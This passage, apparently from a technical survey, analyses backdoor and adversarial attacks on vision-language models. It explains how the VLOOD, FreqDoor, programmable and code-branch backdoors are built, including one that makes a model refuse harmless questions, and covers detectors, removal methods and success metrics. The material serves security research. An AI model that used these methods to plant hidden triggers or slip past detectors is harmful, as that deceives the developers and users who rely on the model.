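| None (unmodified model) | 113.5 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary losses only | 111.9 | 62.7% | 111.4 | 99.9% |
| With CKP | 114.0 | 0% | 111.6 | 0% |
| With CCP | 107.6 | 85.2% | 109.5 | 99.9% |
| With dynamic weighting | 104.0 | 0% | 109.7 | 99.9% |
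| With CKP and CCP | 114.1 | 0% | 111.6 | 0% |
| All three (VLOOD) | 115.0 | 0% | 110.7 | 99.9% |

The ordinary losses alone were enough to implant the phrase, which appeared on almost every triggered image. But it also appeared on 62.7% of ordinary images, where any user would notice it. With CKP, the phrase stopped appearing on ordinary images, but the backdoor also stopped working, as happens when c is too high. Dynamic weighting alone confined the phrase to triggered images but lowered caption quality by almost 10 points. Only the full combination preserved both the backdoor and the quality of ordinary captions.

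The model with the worst failure in the table adds five irrelevant words to most of its captions, yet its caption score is only 1.6 points below the original's. According to the paper, the researchers removed these words before scoring only for triggered images. Leaving them in the other captions should have lowered the score by far more than 1.6 points, so the researchers may have removed them there too.

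The evidence for CCP is also weaker than the final row suggests. CCP is meant to keep triggered captions faithful to the picture, yet adding it to the ordinary losses lowered the score for those captions from 111.4 to 109.5. When Lyu and colleagues replaced it in the full attack with a second copy of the ordinary triggered loss, the score fell more on ordinary images, from 115.0 to 103.7, than on triggered ones. This is possibly because CCP does very little. Its loss flattens as S grows, and once S reaches 10, changing S by 1 alters the loss by less than 0.0001. Embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so S could easily be that large. If so, CCP may have helped mainly by influencing training less than the loss that replaced it.

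The weighting rule also has a gap, because the published formula does not keep λ between 0 and 1. Outside that range, one group of losses would have a negative weight, which would reward mistakes. In practice, the attack worked from five starting values of λ between 0.2 and 1, needing 18 passes through the data from the lowest value and 3 from the highest. Each pass took about 8 minutes on one graphics processor, so the attack took between about 24 minutes and 2.4 hours.

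VLOOD preserved captions much better than answers to questions. On two tests of answering questions about images, BLIP-2's score fell from 45.0 to 39.4 (OK-VQA) and from 66.1 to 60.9 (VQAv2). A developer comparing the copy with the original would notice losses of more than five points. The backdoor may not have caused all of the damage. Lyu and colleagues had fine-tuned the unmodified model on the dataset they tested it on, then trained the altered one on a different dataset. A control model trained on the same 3,000 clean pairs without triggers would have separated the effect of the backdoor from that of the change in dataset, but the paper doesn't include one.

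### A trigger spread across the image

VLOOD's square of noise is visible to anyone who looks closely. Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, spread the trigger over the whole photograph instead. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases carry most of an image's structure, so FreqDoor keeps them and changes only some of the amplitudes, mixing in those of a second image:

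- new amplitude = 0.85 × the photograph's amplitude + 0.15 × the second image's amplitude.

Prodhan and colleagues then trained only the projector, on a mixture of 60% clean and 40% triggered examples. Their objective keeps the first two terms of the general one but replaces the KL term with one that rewards predicted embeddings for pointing in the same direction as those of the correct tokens. The objective doesn't compare the altered model with the original, so it doesn't protect abilities that the clean examples don't exercise.

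On Flickr8k, the attacker's text appeared on 98.4% to 99.8% of triggered images across BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. On COCO, a more varied set of photographs, the rate ranged from 54.5% on LLaVA to 89.3% on BLIP-2.

It is unknown how much FreqDoor reduces ordinary performance, because the paper gives no scores for the unmodified models. It compares the altered model's answers with and without the trigger. BLIP-2 scored 56.1 on ordinary VQAv2 images and 56.0 on triggered ones, but the scores would be just as close if the training had lowered both by ten points. Some of the caption scores are also uncertain. The paper gives BLIP-2's BLEU score on ordinary Flickr8k images as 0.134 in the text and 0.342 in a table.

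Prodhan and colleagues' measurements suggest that their trigger changes images by a fairly large amount, although they call it imperceptible. The reported signal-to-noise ratio of 27.7 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 10/255 per pixel value, more than twice the 4/255 common in attacks on images. The trigger works mainly through gradual, low-frequency changes in brightness and colour, which may be harder to notice than grain. When the researchers restricted it to middle or high frequencies, it was much fainter but worked on at most 4% of images.

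### Choosing the target after training

VLOOD and FreqDoor set the attacker's text before training, so changing it requires retraining the model. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by teaching the model a rule instead of a phrase. In its poisoned examples, a small unrelated picture covers the top-left corner of a photograph, and the caption describes only the small picture. Because the small pictures vary, the model can't memorise one response and instead learns to describe whatever is in the corner and ignore the rest.

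To make the model produce a new caption, the attacker finds or generates a picture that matches the caption. Pasting this picture into the corner would be obvious, so the attacker instead optimises faint noise until a public vision encoder computes similar features for the noisy corner and the pasted picture. Representation-space attacks on unmodified models work similarly, but this one only has to imitate a small picture that the altered model already treats as an instruction.

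The researchers counted an attack as successful when its output was close enough to the intended caption on a standard measure of sentence similarity. With captions and images not used in training, noise of up to 16/255 succeeded on 86% of Flickr8k images for LLaVA-1.6, 82% for MiniGPT-v2 and 78% for Qwen3-VL. Two earlier attacks that tie each trigger to a fixed text scored 0% on a target they had not been trained for.

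The visible version, with the picture pasted in, reached 92% on LLaVA-1.6. But a clean model also described the pasted picture 43% of the time, so a backdoor isn't needed for much of that success. With noise, the clean model did so in under 2% of cases, which makes the noise results better evidence. However, for the results at 16/255, the researchers also blurred a corner of each photograph before adding the noise. In a separate test of one trigger on new images, blurring raised success from 65% to 95%.

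The attacker trained the language model with LoRA, a common technique that leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. This took about 20 minutes. Each noise trigger took a further 5 to 27 minutes, depending on how many images the attacker optimised it on. Ordinary performance changed little. On GQA, a test of visual reasoning, the clean model scored 60.18 and the two poisoned models scored 60.12 and 60.45. On MME, another benchmark, the clean model scored 1,336 for perception and 316 for cognition. The poisoned models scored 24 to 27 points higher on perception and 8 to 11 points lower on cognition. The clean model had been through the same kind of fine-tuning without the poison, a control that VLOOD's evaluation lacks.

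### Attacks through the training data

In Lin and colleagues' attack, someone other than the attacker can unknowingly create the backdoor by running ordinary training on a dataset that contains the poisoned examples, so the attacker doesn't have to publish a model. VLOOD and FreqDoor require the attacker to run the training, because the victim would have no reason to add terms that preserve a backdoor.

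An attacker who supplies only data can't add a KL term or adjust the loss weights, so they depend on the victim's own clean examples to preserve ordinary behaviour. In VLOOD's experiments, training on examples alone produced a backdoor that misfired on most ordinary images, while Lin and colleagues' models kept their scores. This may be because Lin and colleagues used a larger and more varied trigger, which is easier to tell apart from an ordinary photograph, or because half of the examples in VLOOD's case were poisoned.

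Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, but a developer who gathers the data can. Lin and colleagues' poisoned examples are conspicuous because each shows a photograph with a small picture in the corner and a caption that ignores the photograph. Software that checks whether captions match their images might well catch them. The researchers list the visible picture and the changed caption as weaknesses to address in future work.

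### A dormant branch

The attacker can also leave every existing weight alone and change the program that uses them. An open model comes with code that specifies which calculations to perform in which order. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, added a short branch to this code at one layer:

- new features = old features + s · T(question)

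T is 1 if the question contains the trigger word and 0 if it doesn't. The branch adds a fixed vector s when the trigger is present and nothing otherwise, so without the trigger the model computes what it did before it was altered. To find s, the attacker averages the layer's features over inputs that elicit the desired behaviour, subtracts the average over inputs that don't, and multiplies the difference by a strength setting. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless questions, the researchers used 32 prompts that the model refuses and 32 that it answers.

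They paired each of these prompts with a plain black image because features computed from text alone gave a less effective vector. On one test with LLaVA-1.5, the text-only vector made the model refuse 64.8% of questions, and the vector computed with the black image raised this to 98.7%. On Qwen3-VL, the vector computed with the black image produced refusals every time. Other vectors made both models judge every harmful photograph in two test sets harmless, or name BMW as the maker of almost any car.

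Briglia and colleagues report unchanged accuracy on inputs without the trigger, as the formula implies. But the trigger for refusals was the word "image", which people often use when they ask about images. Users would quickly become suspicious of a model that refused every question containing it, so an attacker would need a rarer trigger, such as the look-alike letter from another alphabet that the researchers used in tests on image generators.

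The fixed vector can also make the triggered answers less accurate. The researchers used it to shift the results of BLIP, a model that finds the image matching a written query, towards pictures of women. At their preferred setting, such pictures rose from 15% to 65% of the top results, but the right image came first for 12% of queries, down from 35%.

The four attacks compare as follows.

| Attack | What changes | How much of the model | Cost | Effect on clean performance |
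|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLOOD (Lyu and colleagues) | Weights, through training on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered examples | The projector | 24 minutes to 2.4 hours on one graphics processor | Captions from 1.5 points better to 4.8 worse across models and datasets; questions 5.2 to 5.6 points worse |
| FreqDoor (Prodhan and colleagues) | Weights, through training on clean and triggered examples | The projector | Not reported | Unknown, as there is no score for the original models |
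| Programmable backdoor (Lin and colleagues) | Weights, through poisoned data alone | Small matrices added to the language model | About 20 minutes, plus 5 to 27 minutes per noise trigger | GQA from 0.1 points worse to 0.3 better; MME mixed |
| Architectural backdoor (Briglia and colleagues) | Code | 1–1.5% of the model-definition file, plus one stored vector | No training; features from 64 prompts or 100 images | None without the trigger |

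### What a benchmark score can reveal

Suppose a test has 1,000 independent questions and the original model answers 80% of them correctly. The standard error of this score, meaning how much it typically varies between sets of questions, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the backdoor lowers the model's true accuracy by half a percentage point, the expected drop in score is small enough that a different set of questions could easily produce it.

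Comparing two separate scores is harder still. If each model answers a separate set of 1,000 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Each model would have to answer more than 50,000 questions for a half-point loss to equal two standard errors.

Much of this variation comes from the choice of questions, since an easy set raises both models' scores. Giving both models the same questions removes it. If the altered model fails on 10 of 1,000 questions that the original answered correctly, and succeeds on 5 that the original got wrong, the other 985 don't affect the difference in scores. The standard error of that difference falls to √15/1,000, or about 0.4 points. This is still weak evidence of a real loss, since 15 tosses of a fair coin produce ten or more heads about 15% of the time. At the same rate of disagreement, a half-point loss would equal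 two standard errors with about 2,400 shared questions.

Comparing answers question by question also reveals changes that cancel out in the total. VLOOD's altered BLIP-2 got a higher caption score on ordinary Flickr8k images than the original model. But when Lyu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of captions from both models, it classified only 90% of the pairs as similar in meaning. Some of the other 10% may be false alarms, because GPT-4 counted captions of two girls "playing" and "dancing" in the grass as different in meaning.

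Legitimate fine-tuning also changes a model's answers, so differences from the original's answers show that someone altered the model but not why. The most informative comparison is with a model given the same training without the backdoor, but someone who downloads a model rarely has one. If the backdoor is a separate branch that stays dormant without its trigger, the answers do not differ until an input includes the trigger.

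### Reading the code

Briglia and colleagues tested whether people could find their branch by reading the code. They gave 14 machine-learning practitioners, most of them doctoral students, a clean and an altered version of the files that define Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The participants had 15 minutes to choose which version of each file they preferred, and they received no warning about security. Eight chose the altered Qwen3-VL file, ten chose the altered BLIP file, and nobody raised a security concern.

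The researchers then told the participants that a backdoor might be present, described how it would behave and gave them five more minutes. One participant found it in the Qwen3-VL file, and nobody found it in the BLIP file. Several pointed to harmless code instead.

A professional audit might do better, because the group was small and had little time. But the participants already had the right files, while a real auditor would first have to find them among many others. If a trusted copy of the original file exists, software can do much of this work by listing every line that differs. That narrows the search to the changed 1–1.5%, although a variant with legitimate code changes would also have other differences.

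The branch runs only if the user's software executes the publisher's code. Common loading tools prompt the user for permission first, but many legitimate models also need it, so the prompt is a poor warning. A user who loads the published weights with the original developer's code never runs the branch.

### Watching the model at work

An auditor can also look for signs of the backdoor in the model's internal features. Adding a vector at one layer makes the features change more abruptly there than usual. Briglia and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the features of consecutive layers, first on clean inputs. They then used an isolation forest, an algorithm that flags outliers, to find inputs with an unusual pattern of similarities.

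On Qwen3-VL, this detector flagged all 500 triggered questions and 2.6% of ordinary ones. On BLIP, it flagged 92.4% of triggered queries and 9.9% of ordinary ones. A follow-up analysis of the Qwen3-VL alerts correctly identified the trigger word as the main cause in 499 of the 500 cases.

The detector can find a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, and then its alert may be lost among false ones. If one question in 10,000 contains the trigger, a false-alarm rate of 2.6% produces about 260 false alarms for each real one. The analysis of causes could help, since a word that repeatedly causes alerts would stand out. Briglia and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could spread the change over several layers to make it less abrupt.

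Trained backdoors aren't added at a single layer, and detectors give mixed results on them. Prodhan and colleagues tested three detectors on FreqDoor. One of them, Beatrix, looks for unusual correlations among a model's internal features. With its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 57.6% of triggered images on BLIP-2 but only 5% on LLaVA, which is no better than chance. The paper also reports that the area under Beatrix's curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate is 0.990 out of 1 on BLIP-2. The two BLIP-2 figures can't both be right for the same images, because a detector that catches only 57.6% at 5% false alarms can have an area of at most 0.979.

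Lin and colleagues tested a detector trained on examples of known backdoors. It detected at most 7.5% of their triggered images, perhaps because the backdoors it was trained on all had fixed targets.

Lyu and colleagues report that two defenses, including Beatrix, failed to stop the VLOOD backdoor attack when used to filter poisoned examples out of the training data. These tests matter little to someone who downloads a model, because a publisher who planted a backdoor wouldn't filter the training data or share it.

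A downloader would benefit more from a method that tests the model itself. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes one such method, TABDet, for text-only models. It feeds a suspect model a large set of candidate trigger words and looks for abnormal scores in the final layer. This approach is hard to extend to VLMs because an auditor can't list every patch, blur or mixture of frequencies that might act as a trigger.

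### Restoring or retraining the model

Comparing a model with the original weights shows exactly which parts changed. For VLOOD and FreqDoor, only the projector would differ. That alone wouldn't prove the model has a backdoor, since legitimate fine-tuning of BLIP-2 often changes only its Q-Former too. Putting the original projector back is certain to remove the backdoor, but it also removes any real improvement the publisher made, which was presumably why the user wanted the copy.

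Someone who wants to keep the improvement might train the model further on clean data, but this may not remove the backdoor. Suppose a variant of the earlier toy model computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the score with respect to w₃ is t, which is zero for every clean example, so clean training never changes w₃. A real model doesn't keep its backdoor in a separate weight, so further training may damage the backdoor by accident, but the clean loss doesn't specifically reward removing it.

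Lin and colleagues tested their attack against a related method, neural attention distillation, which uses clean data to purify a model's internal features. It reduced the attack's success only from 92.0% to 89.3% and lowered the model's GQA score by 3.3 points. This is weak evidence that the backdoor resists removal, because the researchers had to adapt a method designed for an older kind of network and applied it to the vision encoder, which their attack had not changed. Purifying the language model, where the backdoor was, might have worked better.

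Briglia and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning can't disable their branch, because the part that detects the trigger has no trainable parameters. The branch will therefore still switch on, but its effect may change, since they computed the vector s for the original model and fine-tuning may alter how later layers respond to it.

VLOOD's component tests are more encouraging for defenders. Distillation, which trained the model to match the original's outputs on clean images, kept the attack from working at all, even though half of the training examples contained the trigger. A defender could try the same method on a model that already has a backdoor. But Lyu and colleagues applied it only while the backdoor was forming, and removing an existing one may be harder.

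## How attack success and preserved function are measured

A covert attack must produce the attacker's answer and leave the model's other answers unchanged. Many papers report these as two separate rates, or report only the first. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026), a paper on hiding objects from VLMs, notes that attacks often break a model's predictions in ways that also damage the image's overall meaning and usefulness. A success rate alone doesn't measure that damage.

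### Separate and joint rates

Suppose an attacker tries an altered image in 100 conversations. The target answer appears in 60 of them, and the ordinary answers stay clean in 70. Because 60 and 70 add up to 130, at least 30 conversations must meet both conditions, and at most 60 can. Finding the exact joint rate requires counting the conversations that meet both.

Multiplying the two rates gives 42%, but this assumes the outcomes are independent, which they probably aren't. When the optimisation fails on an image, the model tends to answer ordinary questions normally but not produce the target output. When an image promotes the target too strongly, the model produces it even in response to ordinary questions. Both patterns lower the joint rate below 42%.

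The same arithmetic applies to published results. On BLIP-2, Cao and colleagues' attack with the preserving term produced the attacker's answer in 83.3% of cases and left 85.2% of the unrelated answers correct, so the joint rate, the share of cases where both held, is between 68.5% and 83.3%. For the older Chain-of-Attack, it is between 42.6% and 60.9%. These ranges don't overlap, so the newer attack has the higher joint rate however the outcomes combine. Without the preserving term, the newer attack's joint rate is between 63.6% and 80.6%. This overlaps with its range with the term, so the separate rates can't show whether the term improved the joint rate.

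Some researchers count an attack as successful only if it meets all their conditions together, as Schlarmann and Hein do for conversations and Zhang and colleagues do with TokRA's three questions. In one extreme case from the TokRA video tests, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, the adapted PA-Attack made the model deny the source in 74.2% of clips but name the target in only 3.9%, and 2.3% met the full criterion.

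### Changed answers and chosen answers

"Attack success rate" can also refer to different events. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for both targeted attacks, which succeed only if the output matches the target text exactly, and untargeted attacks, which succeed if the output differs at all from the answer to the unaltered image. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports a "fooling rate" of 67% and a targeted success rate of 26% for the same attack on Claude 3.5.

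In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) set out to measure this gap. They chose seven target phrases, including a web address, an advertisement and a request for a card number. For each phrase they optimised three "universal" images, one each against groups of two, three and four open models, using 60 questions so that the images would work whatever the user asked. Because these images look nothing like photographs, Liu and Lao used a separately trained noise generator from *AnyAttack* (2024) to convert each one into noise of at most 16/255. They then added the noise to seven ordinary pictures (three photographs and four screenshots or documents).

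Each model then answered 15 questions about each picture, with and without the noise, which gave 6,615 pairs of replies. A program checked whether the wording had changed. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged whether the content had changed substantially and whether anything related to the target had appeared.

| Model | Pairs | Wording changed | Content changed substantially | Any target content |
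|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100% | 79.2% | 0.907% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100% | 56.2% | 0.952% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.565% |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 6,615 | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.756% |

The 0.756% amounts to 50 pairs. In 31 of them, the reply contained only a fragment on the same theme as the target, such as "PRESIDENT" when the target was a claim about a rigged election. Another 17 contained something of the same kind as the target, such as an account number instead of a card number. The remaining 2 pairs (0.030%) counted as containing the exact phrase. In both, the same model answered the same question about the same screenshot of code, but the noise was made for different groups of models. The published reply is not quite an exact match, because it gives the web address without the verb that preceded it in the target.

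One attack changes nearly every reply from three models but almost never makes them produce its intended message. It would look close to perfect under Luo and colleagues' untargeted definition of success but useless under their targeted one.

The overall averages also depend heavily on BLIP-2, which made up a third of the pairs and never changed its reply. Without it, the wording changed in 99.5% of pairs and target content appeared in 1.1%. Liu and Lao report that optimising against more models raised the share of changed replies from 50.0% to 66.2% and then 74.7%. But BLIP-2's share of the pairs fell from a half to a third and then a quarter across those three groups, which accounts for nearly all of the increase.

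A direct white-box attack may succeed more often than these figures suggest. The attacker used gradients only to shape the universal image. The generator that made the final noise had never been trained to preserve a phrase, and nobody adjusted its output against the victim models. Liu and Lao suspect that the generator erases details of the target. They don't report how often the universal images produced the phrase before this step, so we can't tell how much the generator lowered that rate. With the same budget, Wang, Liu and colleagues' direct attacks forced exact sentences from Qwen2.5-VL far more often.

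### BLIP-2's apparent immunity

Liu and Lao call BLIP-2's result the most surprising in their study, because BLIP-2 belonged to every group of models they optimised against. They offer three explanations:

- The noise generator may have removed whatever in the universal image affected BLIP-2.
- The software halves the picture's width and height for BLIP-2, which smooths out fine noise, and the Q-Former then condenses the picture further.
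- BLIP-2's gradients may have been small compared with those of the other models, so the optimisation mostly ignored it.

Showing BLIP-2 the universal image directly would help distinguish the first explanation from the third, but they did not run this test. They still suggest that designs like the Q-Former may provide substantial robustness without extra overhead.

The paper's appendix points to a simpler explanation. BLIP-2 repeated the question word for word for both altered and unaltered pictures. A model that ignores the picture gives the same reply to any version of it, so a score of zero is not evidence that the model is robust.

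The released judgements suggest that this happened throughout. They cover 4,475 distinct combinations of target, question and replies, and the other three models could account for up to 4,410 of these. BLIP-2 would add 105 combinations (7 targets × 15 questions) if it repeated the question every time, and up to 735 if it described seven different pictures. The total fits repetition much better. Something was most likely wrong with how the test prompted BLIP-2.

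Direct attacks on BLIP-2 do work. Luo and colleagues made it answer "unknown" to many different prompts at the same budget of 16/255, counting only exact matches as successes. While they optimised the image, a second optimiser kept altering the prompts to make the target less likely, so the image had to work with more than the original wordings. *Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) repeated these experiments and confirmed the main results, including those for BLIP-2.

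### Keywords, judges and people

To compare wordings, VisInject calculates the similarity of two replies from the runs of characters they share, and counts any score below 0.85 as a change. "A dog is in the photograph" and "The photograph shows a dog" count as changed because they score only 0.50, despite having the same meaning. Replacing "There is a dog in the photograph" with "There is no dog in the photograph" reverses the meaning but counts as unchanged, with a score of 0.95. The models always picked their most probable token, so chance variation in the replies can't explain the changes. But harmless noise of the same size might also alter the wording, and Liu and Lao don't report a comparison with such noise.

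Searching for the target's keywords takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it misses paraphrases and counts replies that mention the target only to reject it. Zhang and colleagues point out that keyword and similarity scores can also be high when a description adds the target but keeps the original content. Small differences in the scoring rule matter when successes are rare. Elsewhere, *VisInject* gives a rate of about 0.2% for the literal phrase, nearly seven times the main figure. The higher rate is apparently left over from an earlier version that relied on keywords.

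A language model can recognise paraphrases, but someone has to check its judgements. *AnyAttack* asks the attacked model itself whether the target text is relevant to the altered image, and counts "partially relevant" as a success. This criterion is far looser than requiring the model to produce a particular phrase, which helps explain how a generator can do well on the relevance test and so badly on the phrase test.

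Liu and Lao say they checked their judge, DeepSeek, "against a human labeller", but the labeller was another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. It rated 100 randomly chosen pairs without seeing DeepSeek's ratings, along with 10 hand-picked successes. They added the successes because, at a success rate of 0.756%, 100 random pairs would probably include at most one. The two models may share errors that a person would notice.

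They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

- κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the simple question of whether any target content appeared, kappa was 0.76, conventionally called substantial agreement. Together with the other published details, this implies that Claude found target content in 11 of the 110 pairs and DeepSeek in 7 of those 11, so two judges can reach substantial agreement even when one misses more than a third of the successes the other finds.

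A sample of 99 pairs is too small to support Liu and Lao's conclusion that their success rates are, if anything, too low. They base this on DeepSeek never reporting target content in the sample where Claude found none. If DeepSeek wrongly reported target content in 0.5% of pairs, it would still have a 61% chance of making no such mistake in 99 pairs. At that error rate, it would produce about 22 false successes among the 4,410 pairs from the three working models, nearly half of the 50 successes reported.

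People could settle this with modest effort by reading all 50 of these pairs and several hundred of the others, without being told which group each pair came from. Human checks in this field tend to be smaller, such as Schlarmann and Hein's, which covered only 28 replies.

### What "imperceptible" means

Researchers also need to show that the altered image looks normal. One common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

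- PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / typical change)

The typical change is the root mean square of the changes to all pixel values, in steps of 1/255. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. The altered pictures in *VisInject* have a PSNR of about 25.2, which corresponds to a typical change of 14 steps. Most values must therefore have moved close to the 16-step limit.

Unlike PSNR, the structural similarity index (SSIM) takes account of where the changes are, because it compares small patches by brightness, contrast and pattern. It equals 1 for identical images. If random noise moves every value up or down by 4 steps, the PSNR is 36.1 for any patch. With the usual constants, the SSIM is about 0.81 for a patch of nearly uniform sky, whose values have a standard deviation of 2, and 0.995 for a patch of gravel with a standard deviation of 40. SSIM is closer to what people notice, but neither measures whether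 a model still answers normally. The jailbreak and self-interpreting images had the same pixel limit but opposite effects on ordinary answers.

Papers differ on which budgets they call imperceptible. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), for example, calls 8/255 imperceptible and 64/255 perceptible. The table compares these labels with those in other papers and gives the PSNR when every pixel value changes by the full budget.

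| Budget | Share of the full range | PSNR at the limit | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 36.1 | Imperceptible (Zhang and colleagues) |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 30.1 | Imperceptible (*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*) |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 24.0 | Imperceptible (Liu and Lao) |
| 51/255 | 20% | 14.0 | Imperceptible (Zini and colleagues) |
| 64/255 | 25.1% | 12.0 | Perceptible (*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*) |

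The label is already doubtful for entries well above the bottom of the table. GPT-4o described distortion in one of the altered screenshots that Liu and Lao uploaded to it, although they did not keep the transcript.

Even with equal budgets, attacks can differ in difficulty, so success rates at the same ε, such as 8/255, aren't directly comparable. An image of 448 × 448 pixels gives the attacker four times as many values to change as one of 224 × 224. Zhang and colleagues' budgets also don't account for the difficulty of surviving compression or resizing. In the shopping test of *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, the attacker controls only one product photograph on a page, and the software shrinks it to half its size, compresses it and enlarges it again.

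### Choosing the images that work

If one attempt in four works, an attacker who makes four independent attempts and keeps the best has a 68% chance of getting a working image. The 25% rate measures the method itself, while the 68% rate measures what this attacker can achieve with four times the computation.

Researchers also inflate the success rate if they choose the best image by its results on the test conversations and then report those same results. If three images each work in exactly half of all conversations and each is tested in 20, the best of the three will score nearly 60% on average by luck alone. In 20 new conversations, it would average 50%. Dobre and colleagues' rates for summarised conversations have this bias. Testing the chosen image on a separate set of conversations would have avoided it.

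Leaving out failures can have a much larger effect. Arokiaraj and colleagues' coconut attack succeeded on 19% of all photographs, but on 81% of those where the first stage of the optimisation had worked.

### When success is an action

An agent that operates a browser can describe the wrong product and still click the right one. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) therefore scores attacks only after the browser has acted, and reports success on single steps and multi-step tasks separately. These rates can differ widely. For example, an attack that steers each step 80% of the time, independently of the other steps, would complete a three-step purchase only about 51% of the time.

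For *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, Paredes La Torre (2026) built a small online shop to test agents based on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Each agent receives a command such as "buy a sweater", sends screenshots of the shop to the model and carries out the clicks the model returns. One product photograph in the shop contains an adversarial change of up to 16/255.

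Two of the three attacks, PGD and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), compute gradients through the victim model. They follow the same procedure, except that PGD starts from a random point and BIM starts from the unaltered image. The third attack uses four public CLIP encoders. Each condition had 630 trials.

| Condition | LLaVA: correct purchases | LLaVA: reported ASR | Qwen2.5-VL: correct purchases | Qwen2.5-VL: reported ASR |
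|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 90.2% | – | 98.3% | – |
| BIM | 47.4% | 52.6% | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| PGD | 46.2% | 53.8% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| CLIP-based attack | 33.1% | 66.9% | 84.5% | 15.5% |

Paredes La Torre defines success as the agent buying the attacker's product instead of the one the user asked for. But every reported success rate is exactly 100% minus the rate of correct purchases, so it includes all errors, whatever the agent bought. Even with no attack, this measure gives a success rate of 9.8% for LLaVA and 1.7% for Qwen2.5-VL. Subtracting these baseline rates leaves an effect of 43 to 57 percentage points on LLaVA and 5 to 14 on Qwen2.5-VL. The attacks clearly disrupt LLaVA's shopping, but the figures don't show how often the agent bought the attacker's product.

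The paper presents two examples as successful attacks, both using an altered photograph of a sweatshirt. In the first, the user asks for a sweater and the agent picks the sweatshirt, which is arguably what the user wanted, apart from its price of $7,400. In the second, the user asks for trousers and the agent picks a golf bag. This earns the attacker nothing and spoils an unrelated purchase, which could alert the user.

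The CLIP-based attack has the highest reported success, but its objective only pushes the photograph's features away from their original values, so it can confuse the agent but cannot direct it to a particular product. Although the paper treats this attack as having no access to the victim's weights, one of the four vision encoders the attack uses is LLaVA-1.5's own. Its strong result on LLaVA therefore comes partly from attacking the model's encoder directly.

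*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* uses a stricter measure for its shop, where the attack succeeds only if the agent picks the attacker's product out of five. An agent that clicked at random would still pick it 20% of the time, so the success rate must be compared with the rate for an unaltered photograph. Sample size and realism also limit these tests. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which also attacks shopping agents, acknowledges that it uses only 200 scenarios and simulated shops.

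Paredes La Torre attributes the difference between LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL to their architectures and calls Qwen2.5-VL significantly more robust. It was more robust to these three attacks, but TokRA succeeded far more often on the same model with half the budget. The two results don't contradict each other, because altering one photograph within a screenshot is harder than altering the whole image. Still, the low success rates in the shop may be due as much to weak attacks as to a robust model.

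## Whether an attack built on an open model works elsewhere

A white-box attacker needs the weights of the model the victim uses. The attacker often can't get them, because the victim relies on a company's private variant of an open model or on a closed commercial service. The attacker can still optimise an image on an open model, called a surrogate, and hope that the attack transfers to the victim's model.

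### Why a perturbation carries over

A small change to an image changes the victim model's loss by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of each value's change times the derivative of the loss with respect to that value. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) therefore links transfer to how closely the surrogate model's gradients align with the victim's.

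In the linear toy model, moving all 150,528 pixel values by 4/255 raises the surrogate's score by 2.36. If the victim's weights are also +0.001 or −0.001, and their signs match the surrogate's for 90% of the values, the same image raises the victim's score by 1.89. If the signs match for 60%, the score rises by 0.47, which lifts the target word's probability only from 10% to 15%. At 50%, the changes cancel out and the score stays the same.

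Gradients are most likely to align when two models share parts. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same vision encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, so an image that changes the encoder's features affects the input to both language models. Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL each have their own encoder. Separately trained encoders may still compute similar features, since they all have to distinguish the same kinds of objects, such as cats and dogs.

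Transfer can fail if the attack relies on quirks of the surrogate model or if the victim model's encoder computes different features. The victim's software may also resize or compress the image, removing part of the adversarial change.

### Fine-tuned descendants

Fine-tuning starts from a model's existing weights, so the fine-tuned model is usually similar to the original. Schlarmann and Hein optimised Visual Memory Injection images on Qwen3-VL and then tried them on two models fine-tuned from it, SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages and QoQ-Med3 for clinical use. The attack succeeded about as often on both as on Qwen3-VL.

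The test covered only the GameStop recommendation on the 20 landmark photographs, but it used the same joint criterion as the main experiments. Keeping fine-tuned weights private may therefore give a company little protection if an attacker can work out which open model the company started from.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues found in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) that training a model further can considerably weaken an attack on it. They optimised universal jailbreak images, each meant to make a model comply with many harmful requests, and had Claude 3 Opus score the replies. They attacked a VLM after one pass through its training data, then tested the image on later versions from the same training run. The score was about 87.5% on the attacked version and about 40% after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack.

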